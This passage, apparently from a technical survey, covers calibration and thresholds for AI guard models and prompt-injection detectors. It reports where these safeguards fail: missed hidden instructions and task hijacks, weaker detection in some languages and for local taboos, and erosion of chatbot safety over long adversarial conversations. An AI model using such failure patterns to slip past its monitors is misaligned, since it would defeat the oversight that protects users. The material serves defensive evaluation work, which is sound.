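$$\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score} - \text{share of attacks}\,\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\,\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_b}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr|.$$

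Suppose the detector gives $m$ attacks a score of at most $e$, where $e$ is close to 0. Each attack changes the sum in its bin by $1 - p_i$, which is at most 1, so together they add at most $m/N$ to the pooled ECE. If harmless traffic grows while $m$ stays the same, $m/N$ shrinks towards zero. Severity averages only over the missed attacks, so it stays at $1 - e$ or higher.

Ten confidently missed attacks among 10,000 items can add at most 0.1 percentage points to ECE, and may add nothing. For example, if 1% of items are attacks and a detector scores every item 0.01, its ECE is zero, like Classifier B's in the first section, but its severity is 0.99 at any threshold above 0.01.

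Such a detector fails at ranking, not at calibration, so high severity is not evidence of miscalibration by itself.

On a test of hidden instructions with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, which would pass most calibration checks. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, measured as the average distance of their scores from 1. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up 7.2% of it, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065. The pooled figure is therefore probably low because it averages the large error on attacks with results from many more harmless documents.

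The detector caught 78% of these attacks, because its threshold was 0.004 and most of them scored slightly higher. It missed 69% of task hijacks. Biswas writes that the detector was well calibrated by pooled ECE "exactly where it was most dangerous", but judging by the miss rates, it appears to have been more dangerous on task hijacks. The calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone means that anyone who read the scores as probabilities would be badly misled, but it is a poor measure of how well the detector works with a threshold suited to its scores.

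### Other languages

The best evidence on languages comes from Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each possible answer to a question. The tasks included content safety, reasoning and reading. Each model answered matching items in English and 13 other languages. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of its accepted English answers were right, then applied that threshold to the other languages.

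| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% |
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 points | −1.8 points | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |

Confidence fell in every language, but on average only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted fewer answers. Average ECE was 7.2% in English and 9.8% in Thai, the highest of the paper's three figures for other languages.

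Confidence followed accuracy less closely on safety tasks than on most others. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points while confidence fell by 1.3, and in Swahili the gap between the two widened by 11.6 points.

Measured accuracy depends partly on who translated the test. Across all tasks, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items translated by people and by 0.6 on items translated by a language model. Some of that difference comes from the mix of tasks and languages, but when Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of identical items, the models scored higher on the machine version in all 23 comparisons. The safety results for Tamil therefore probably look too good. Accuracy fell by 5 points in Tamil and 15 in Swahili, but a language model had translated the Tamil toxicity items, while people had translated the Swahili ones.

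The loss also depends on the underlying model, and an English benchmark would not have shown this. Decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, and those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that a single threshold leads models to accept different shares of answers in different languages, and that translating the inputs narrows the gaps. As a possible cause, it cites other researchers' finding that instruction training in widely used languages raises a model's confidence in rarer ones without a matching gain in accuracy.

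### Local subjects

The evidence on guard models concerns ranking more than calibration. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, with items that native speakers had written or checked. On general prompts, Llama Guard 4's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 92.6% in English to 84.6% in the other languages. Qwen3Guard and the older Llama Guard 3 each lost only about 3.5 points.

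Unfamiliar subject matter seems to have been harder than unfamiliar language. One part of the benchmark contains requests for content that offends local customs or taboos. Across the models tested, results on this part were about 36 points worse than on prompts about local topics whose intent was clear. The drop was the same in English as in the regional languages, so translating everything into English would not solve the problem. Part of the drop is an artefact of the measure, which falls when a smaller share of items is harmful, because this part of the benchmark includes many borderline items that count as safe.

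### Long conversations

Much less is known about calibration in long conversations. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) introduces a version of ECE that measures calibration at every turn, and finds that language models don't make good use of the conversation so far when they estimate their confidence. The paper studies general-purpose models, and no comparable per-turn figures seem to exist for guards.

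This gap also affects other safety research. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that chatbots that refuse at first can become less safe as a user persists. Llama Guard 4 was the judge throughout. If a hostile conversation also changes how the judge scores a given reply, some of the measured decline comes from the judge rather than the chatbots. The researchers compared scores based on the whole conversation with those based on the current turn alone, but they describe this as only an initial check.

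### Why unfamiliar text gets confident scores

Tasawong and colleagues tested whether guards' scores reflect uncertainty. They labelled an item "sensitive" when their annotators reached no clear majority, and expected three models to give such items middling scores. None did, and the models usually scored these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

A likely explanation is that these classifiers learn to raise their scores when they detect features that accompanied harm in the training data. A text that is harmful in an unfamiliar way may have none of those features and so get the same low score as a recipe. Ordinary training on labels doesn't teach a classifier to distinguish familiar, harmless text from text unlike anything in its training data. Biswas found evidence for this explanation in the injection detectors, which responded mainly to harmful or suspicious wording and largely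 ignored whether a document contained a planted instruction.

If guards depend too much on wording, training them to give paraphrases the same score should improve their calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that such training cut ECE by 35% to 40% for Llama Guard models on BeaverTails. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% afterwards. Granite Guardian models, which were better calibrated to begin with, changed little.

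An operator might instead add a separate check for unfamiliar text. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the original attacks from those in each new test set, and it was almost perfect on every set. But it distinguished the jailbreak prompts just as well as the hidden instructions, even though the detectors caught most of the jailbreaks. A simple novelty check would therefore have flagged both without showing where the detectors were failing.

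Predicting a guardrail's errors looks more promising. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is right, and tests it on datasets it has not seen. The baseline trusts every verdict, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. Methods that put examples in the second model's prompt beat this baseline by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, and two of the three methods beat it on 11 of 13 datasets. The second model could therefore predict some of the guardrails' mistakes on unfamiliar data.

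## Methods for recalibrating the scores

Recalibration adjusts a guard model's scores to better match the observed rate of harm, without changing the model's weights. Most methods transform each score's log-odds, written $\ell$ below, and convert the result back into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Method | Data it needs | What it fits | Can it change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5? |
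|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | One number | No |
| Platt scaling | Labelled examples | Two numbers | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | More labelled examples | A rising staircase | Yes |
| Contextual calibration | One blank input | One shift | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled inputs | One shift | Yes |

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number:

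$$\hat{s} = \sigma(\ell / T).$$

The developer usually picks the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples. A score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89. Dividing by $T = 3$ gives 1.30, which converts back to a score of 0.785. A score of 0.02 becomes 0.215. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change, but verdicts at other thresholds can. A threshold of 0.9 on the new scale corresponds to 0.9986 on the old one.

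Temperature scaling applies the same correction to "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, even when only one kind is overconfident. Liu and colleagues' error rates for Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix prompts imply that about 92% of its "unsafe" verdicts are right but only 78% of its "safe" ones. If the model gives both kinds a confidence of 0.95, no single temperature can calibrate both.

Temperature scaling cannot push confidence below 0.5 when a classifier has two possible verdicts. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, the calibration error must exceed the difference between 0.5 and the accuracy. Shen tested this on multiple-choice questions, where small models are often right less than half the time. A guard with two possible verdicts seldom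 has accuracy that low, except on a benchmark whose policy differs from its own.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$\hat{s} = \sigma(a\ell + b).$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$, and the prevalence correction is the case where $a = 1$. The shift $b$ suits a guard that errs mostly in one direction. With $a = 1/3$ and $b = 1$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.91, and every item that originally scored above 0.047 scores above 0.5. A guard that misses a lot of harm would flag more of it, along with more harmless items.

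In Shen's tests of Gemma3-1B on school science questions, temperature scaling cut ECE from 68.7% to 26.2%, while Platt scaling, which also applies a shift, cut it to 3.0%. But the model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52), so the corrected confidence conveyed little more than the model's average accuracy.

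### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula for the relationship between score and harm. It finds the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(g(s_i) - y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, on the sole condition that $g$ never falls as the score rises. To compute it, one sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the larger share of harmful items. Each group's new score is its share of harmful items.

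Suppose five items score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and those at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 are harmful. The harmful item at 0.4 scores below the harmless one at 0.6, so isotonic regression pools the two and gives both 0.5, the fraction of the pair that is harmful. The new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method overfits here, since a score of 1 implies certainty but is based on only two items.

The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression depends largely on how many labels there are. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which concerns database queries answered by language models, criticises Platt scaling for assuming a linear relationship in log-odds and isotonic regression for overfitting when labels are scarce. It instead uses a smooth curve with a penalty on wiggles. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use tools, had only 60 calibration examples. It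 uses Platt scaling, which cut the raw score's ECE by a factor of about 6.5, to 1.3%, although isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score.

*UCCI* (2026), which describes a system that routes questions between a small and a large language model, favours isotonic regression, which gave an ECE of 3%, compared with 8% for temperature scaling and 12% with no correction. But these figures were measured on the calibration set, the same data used to fit the methods, which gives isotonic regression an advantage because it is more flexible.

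### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration treats the guard's verdict on an empty input as its built-in bias and divides it out:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{blank})}.$$

For two labels, contextual calibration subtracts the log-odds the classifier gives a blank input from the log-odds it gives every item. If the classifier gives a blank message a harm score of 0.2, a prompt that also scores 0.2 moves to 0.5.

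Contextual calibration comes from work on general-purpose language models, where an empty input gives no reason to prefer one label over another. That assumption fits safety classification poorly, because a blank message is harmless. A guard model that labels it safe with 99% confidence is right, but contextual calibration treats that confidence as bias.

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the average prediction over $M$ unlabelled inputs:

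$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar{p}(y)}, \qquad \bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i).$$

An item with an average harm score therefore ends up at 0.5, which may be reasonable when about half the batch is harmful. But if ordinary traffic averages 0.02, every message that scored above 0.02 now scores above 0.5.

### Effects on the ranking

If a correction $g$ is strictly increasing, the items with $g(s) \ge t$ are exactly those with $s \ge g^{-1}(t)$. The same combinations of recall and false-alarm rate therefore remain available at different thresholds, and AUROC stays the same. This holds for temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration, and for Platt scaling when $a > 0$, so none of these methods can raise a guard's recall at a fixed false-alarm rate such as 1%.

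Isotonic regression can leave an operator with fewer thresholds to choose from, because it can give the same score to items whose original scores differed, and tied items fall on the same side of any threshold. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. With five levels, one threshold might flag 0.2% of harmless items and the next lower one 3%, with no option in between.

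A shift can also change which items look uncertain. Suppose one prompt scores 0.05 and another 0.60. The second is less certain because it is closer to 0.5. Adding 3 to the log-odds moves the scores to 0.51 and 0.97. The second prompt still ranks as more harmful, but a system that sends the least confident verdicts to reviewers would now send the first prompt instead of the second. Temperature scaling avoids this because it preserves the order of both harm scores and confidence.

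A strictly increasing correction cannot separate tied scores. It therefore cannot fix the scores of the reasoning guard that Na tested, nearly all of which were zero or one, unless higher precision reveals differences between them.

### Liu and colleagues' comparison

Liu and colleagues tried three of the methods on their nine guards. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, chosen because it is small, and used that temperature on every other dataset. A single space served as the blank input for contextual calibration, and each full test set as the batch for batch calibration. These are the average ECEs:

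| Guard | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis (defensive) | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
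| **Replies** | | | | |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| Aegis (defensive) | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
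| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

"On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation" concludes that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for replies. On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average calibration error of every guard model except WildGuard.

Most of that advantage comes from the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. Five of the six guards classify a blank prompt as safe, so contextual calibration pushes their scores towards "unsafe", which tends to look like an improvement when every prompt is harmful. On the five mixed prompt sets, it helped only the original Llama Guard (from 19.7% to 17.8%) and the defensive Aegis guard (from 19.7% to 15.2%). It made the other four worse, though the permissive Aegis guard only slightly.

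The correction shifted WildGuard's scores the most. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction adds 5.3 to every prompt's log-odds of harm, which raises a harm score of 0.02 to 0.80. Its ECE fell almost to zero on the two all-harmful sets but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat. Only the defensive Aegis guard rates a blank prompt as unsafe, with a probability of 71%. It has a real bias towards flagging, and removing that bias improved its calibration.

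The same pattern appears for replies. All five guards that assigned a blank reply at least an 89% probability of being safe got worse after correction, by 6.6 to 21.9 percentage points. MD-Judge, the best calibrated on replies before correction, worsened the most.

Batch calibration raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards, again largely because of the test sets that contain only harmful prompts. On one of these, SimpleSafetyTests, the defensive Aegis guard's ECE rose from 9.7% to 43.0%.

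On jailbreak prompts, contextual calibration lowered the six guards' average from 51% to 44%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 49%. Contextual calibration probably helped here too by pushing scores towards "unsafe", since the prompts come from harmful requests. It pushes the defensive Aegis guard towards "safe" instead, and that guard's result worsened from 40% to 55%.

### Much better results with other data

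Later studies report far larger improvements. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* applied isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling to 18 guardrail models on ten benchmarks. ECE started between 6% and 28% and fell below 2.5% in most cases.

Hu fitted one temperature per general-purpose model on half of the pooled Safety-Flag items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

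| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

On average, the correction reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B still had a high ECE afterwards, and it still flagged 85% of harmless items because a temperature can't change its verdicts. Hu also tested a version of this model retrained on another model's reasoning. Its ECE was similar, at 10.9% without correction, but it flagged only 17% of harmless items.

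Temperature scaling can produce a low ECE even when the scores are uninformative. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 53.6% of the items, so a temperature high enough to bring every confidence down to 50% would leave an ECE of only 3.6%. Hu's fit avoided this because it minimised negative log-likelihood, which penalises uninformative scores.

### Does the fitting data explain the gap?

In Hu's experiment, the fitting and test items came from the same seven benchmarks in the same proportions. Liu and colleagues instead fitted on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are deliberately unusual, and tested on everything else. The XSTest temperature reduced the six guards' average ECE from 15.6% to 11% on XSTest, but didn't improve it on the other four mixed prompt sets, where it went from 19.6% to 19.7%.

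They also ran a direct test, fitting the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set and measuring ECE on its test set.

| Guard | No correction | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| **Replies** | | | |
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
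| Llama Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred relevant examples did much more to lower ECE than the 450 in XSTest, so matching the data clearly matters. But prompt ECE stayed above 16%, so the choice of data explains only part of the gap between these results and the later ones.

Another likely cause is that Liu and colleagues limited the temperature to at most 5, while five of Hu's six fitted temperatures were higher. In *Guarding the Meaning*, the fitted temperatures for Llama Guard 3 also stopped at a maximum of 5. The guards' lopsided errors may also contribute, since correcting them requires shifting the scores. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* included two methods that can do this, and its figures are probably also better because it fitted and tested on similar data.

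The best temperature can vary widely between tasks. Shen found that for Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. A temperature fitted on the first task would have left the model's overconfidence on the second almost unchanged. *UniGuard* tested a small guard on logs of AI agents' actions in an unfamiliar format and on unfamiliar safety policies. Temperature scaling fitted on examples like the guard's training data reduced average ECE from 30.0% to 18.5%. Contextual calibration did better, reducing it to 15.3%, although it had performed poorly with Liu and colleagues' guards.

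A deployer should not expect a temperature taken from a paper or fitted on a public benchmark to work on their own traffic. Without labels, they can't check whether a correction has helped or hurt, so the safest course is to leave the scores alone and use them only to rank items. One exception might be a guard that classifies a blank message as unsafe, because that bias is evident without labels and contextual calibration removes it.

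Even a small labelled sample from the deployer's own traffic would be more useful than a large public one, but if 1% of messages are harmful, 100 random messages will contain only about one harmful example. Sampling equal numbers of messages from each range of scores finds more harmful ones without changing the share of messages that are harmful at each score, so the deployer can fit a correction directly. A sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages overstates that share, so scores recalibrated on it still need the prevalence correction.

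### Corrections made during training

Developers can also try to improve calibration while training the guard. *Guarding the Meaning* does this without labels. A language model rewrites each chatbot reply in several ways that keep its meaning, and the guard scores all the versions. Training then moves the scores towards a shared target.

If the guard scores a few versions as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores, so that these outliers can't make the reply look safe. If it scores a few as much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

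The paper describes the reduction in ECE for Llama Guard 3 as 35% to 40%, but its results on BeaverTails give about 35% for the 1-billion-parameter version and 29% for the 8-billion one. Its comparison with temperature scaling also puts the benefit in perspective:

| Guard | Original | Temperature only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 12.0% |
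| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 17.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4% | 32.2% | 42.8% | 22.0% |

For both Llama Guard models, fitting a single number, the temperature, improved calibration slightly more than retraining did. Retraining also raised the larger model's accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5% and made its verdicts more consistent across rewordings. But it worsened the calibration of both Granite Guardian models, and their fitted temperatures below 1 show that they had become underconfident.

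These results also depend on the training target. The larger Llama Guard model still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 22.9% after training towards the plain average of the scores.

*UniGuard* penalises miscalibration directly. Its developers rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a prompt, a chatbot reply, a longer conversation and a log of an agent's actions. For each version $i$, they compare the guard's confidence $c_i$ with $r_i$, the average probability that the guard gives the correct label on the other versions of the same case. If $d_i$ is the confidence minus that average, the extra penalty for version $i$ is

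$$\begin{cases} w_o\,(d_i - m_o)^2 & \text{if } d_i > m_o \text{ (overconfident)} \\ w_u\,(d_i + m_u)^2 & \text{if } d_i < -m_u \text{ (underconfident)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The margins $m_o$ and $m_u$ allow small differences without a penalty. The developers set the weight $w_o$ higher than $w_u$ because an underconfident verdict can go to a reviewer, whereas an overconfident error takes effect without review.

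On the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, *UniGuard* had an average ECE of 7.9%, compared with 30.0% for the version trained without this loss. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature, came closest at 10.3%. F1 was about the same for all of them, so the loss improved calibration but didn't make the guard noticeably better at telling harmful from harmless inputs.

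This is the best evidence so far that a calibration improvement can carry over to unfamiliar inputs. It comes from one guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on largely synthetic data and tested by the method's developers. The new inputs differed in format and policy, and the developers don't claim that the benefit extends to entirely new kinds of harm.

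## Choosing the threshold between over-blocking and missed harm

Even after recalibrating the scores, the operator has to choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. If the operator can state that number and the scores are calibrated, a short formula gives the threshold. Otherwise, the operator can use cruder methods, some of which work better than the formula when the scores are bad.

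### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, $c_{FA}$ the cost of blocking a harmless message and $c_{miss}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{miss}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p\,c_{miss} > (1-p)\,c_{FA}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA} + c_{miss}}.$$

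The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. It is 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad, 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

How to weigh over-blocking against missed harm depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests leaning permissive for social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools, and restrictive for clinical tools and child safety. It presents this as a reason to choose one guard model over another, but an operator may get the same effect by moving the threshold of the guard they already have.

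The rule uses the probability of harm in the operator's own traffic, so scores calibrated on a benchmark where half the examples are harmful must first be corrected for the prevalence of harm in that traffic.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose a guard's scores become accurate only after temperature scaling with $T = 3$, but the operator applies the threshold of 0.10 to the raw scores. A raw score of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the log-odds by 3 takes the cube root of the odds, which gives 1 to 2.08, or a probability of 0.32. The operator therefore lets through messages with up to a 32% chance of being harmful. For a message just below that limit, the expected loss is 2.9 times that of a false alarm if the message is let through and 0.7 times if it is blocked.

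To block everything with at least a 10% chance of harm, the operator has to cube the odds of 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 729, or a raw threshold of 0.0014.

The temperatures that Hu fitted to six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a raw threshold of 0.10 lets through messages with up to a 44% chance of harm. Blocking messages at a 10% chance of harm would require a raw threshold of about three in a billion, which is too small to choose by intuition and leaves hardly any room for error in the fitted temperature.

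Overconfidence of this kind moves the effective threshold towards 0.5 from either side. An operator who considers false alarms nine times as bad as misses would set the threshold at 0.90, but with $T = 3$ the guard would block messages whose actual chance of harm is as low as 68%. A threshold of exactly 0.5 is unaffected, unless the guard's errors lean in one direction and its scores need a shift as well.

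### Counting the costs instead

An operator with labelled traffic can apply the same costs without calibrated scores, by trying each threshold and adding up the errors. Hu writes the average cost per message as

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence, $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the two error rates. One false alarm costs 1.

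The formula also shows when it pays to lower the threshold. If doing so raises recall by $\Delta r$ and the false-alarm rate by $\Delta f$, the average cost falls when

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\lambda}.$$

When 1% of traffic is harmful and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate raises recall by at least 11 points.

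### Three methods that leave out the costs

Many operators can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, or have too few harmful examples to measure error rates. They can instead use a default threshold, or base the threshold on a benchmark measure or a limit on false alarms.

| Method | What it needs | Where it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Calibrated scores and a cost ratio | Stable traffic, and costs that people can compare | Overconfidence moves the threshold |
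| Default of 0.5 | Nothing | No labelled data, and errors that are about equally bad | Many guards miss a lot of harm there |
| Best F1 | Labelled harmful and harmless examples | Test data with the same prevalence as the traffic | The best threshold changes with prevalence |
| False-alarm budget | Scores for a large sample of ordinary traffic | Rare harm, or a fixed number of reviewers | It sets no limit on misses |

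An operator who takes a guard's written verdict is using a default threshold of 0.5. Some software built on numerical scores also uses this default. For example, *openai moderation guardrail*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, describes a wrapper for OpenAI's moderation service that blocks content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds 0.5. A developer can lower that number to catch borderline content, but raising it has no effect on content that OpenAI flags, because either condition is enough to block.

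The default threshold has some advantages. It needs no data, and simple overconfidence doesn't change which side of it a score falls on. Most published error rates also apply at that threshold, so the operator has some idea of what error rates to expect.

Tasawong and colleagues varied the threshold for three models on their Southeast Asian benchmark. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, on both prompts and replies. They conclude that testing guards only at 0.5 may considerably understate their performance. Changing the threshold had little effect on the third model, the general-purpose Gemma-3 27B, which flagged too much at every setting, so an operator could do little to correct its over-blocking this way.

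Maximising F1 on validation data imposes a relative weighting of over-blocking and missed harm that the operator never chose. F1 equals twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the number of items flagged plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item with probability $p$ of being harmful adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $2p$ exceeds the current F1. On calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the maximum F1.

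Maximizing F1 gives a classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 a threshold of 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A worse classifier, with a best F1 of 0.4, gets a threshold of 0.2, which treats a miss as four times as bad. The ratio depends on how good the classifier is, when it should depend on the harm. It also never falls below 1, so maximizing F1 can't suit a product in which false alarms are worse than misses.

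By the same reasoning, if the two guards' peak F1 at the 0.1 threshold was about 0.8, then about 40% of the items scoring near 0.1 were harmful. Those scores were far too low, which is consistent with the guards missing harm on other benchmarks. But 0.1 isn't necessarily a good threshold in general. In traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, correcting for prevalence lowers that 40% to 0.7%, and an operator who flagged messages scoring near 0.1 would get more than 100 false alarms for each harmful one.

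Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, report how their company's prompt-injection detector performs at two thresholds, over 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets:

| Threshold chosen by | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 on the test data | F1 if 1% were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% | 32% |
| Best F1 with at most 1% false alarms | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% | 65% |

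About 73% of the test samples are attacks, so false alarms barely affect F1 on the test data. The last column shows F1 for the same error rates in traffic with 1% attacks. There, the threshold with the best test F1 has by far the worse F1. At that prevalence, accepting its extra false alarms would make sense only if a miss were roughly 90 times as bad as a false alarm.

F1 can also leave the threshold poorly determined. Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold with the best F1 separately in each of five splits of the data and got values from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. F1 seems to have been nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, so chance differences between the splits determined which threshold scored highest. This seems more accurate than their description of the five thresholds as tightly clustered. An operator could pick whichever end of the range suits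 the product.

An operator can set the threshold from a false-alarm budget, which is the share of harmless traffic the classifier may flag. The operator scores a sample of harmless messages and chooses the threshold that flags that share. With 10,000 messages and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score.

This doesn't require calibrated probabilities, because it uses only the order of the scores. A guard that gives every harmless message a score between 0.6 and 0.9 can still meet a 1% budget.

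The method instead needs a sample that resembles the traffic and is large enough to estimate the top of the score distribution reliably. If an operator sets the threshold at the tenth highest of 1,000 scores, the true false-alarm rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. With the 100th highest of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. (A later section covers thresholds with formal guarantees.) The scores also need enough distinct values near the top. Guards that reason before giving a verdict lose so much recall at strict false-alarm limits partly because their scores have too few.

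When harm is rare, an operator needs few labels to set a threshold that limits false alarms. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the operator flags the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 1.001%. The operator still needs labels to measure how much harm the threshold misses.

A budget suits a team that can review a fixed number of messages a day, or an operator who knows how many wrongful refusals users will put up with. Goehausen and Sousa chose 1% as roughly the rate above which people start to ignore or bypass a detector.

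### Strict limits can change which detector is best

A detector with a high AUROC can fail at a strict false-alarm limit because AUROC gives little weight to the few highest-scoring harmless prompts. Suppose slightly more than 1% of harmless prompts score above every attack, and the rest score below every attack. AUROC is then about 0.99, but recall at a 1% false-alarm limit is zero.

Something like this happened in the tests by Akinrele and Gowda. They chose each detector's threshold for the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts) on 149 validation prompts, then froze it. Separately, they measured recall at fixed false-alarm rates. These are some of the results on 384 harmful requests and 384 ordinary instructions from datasets that the detectors had not seen in training, averaged over three training splits:

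| Detector | AUROC | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa plus a rule-based score | 0.867 | 0.750 | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.854 | 0.753 | 33.7% | 58.5% |
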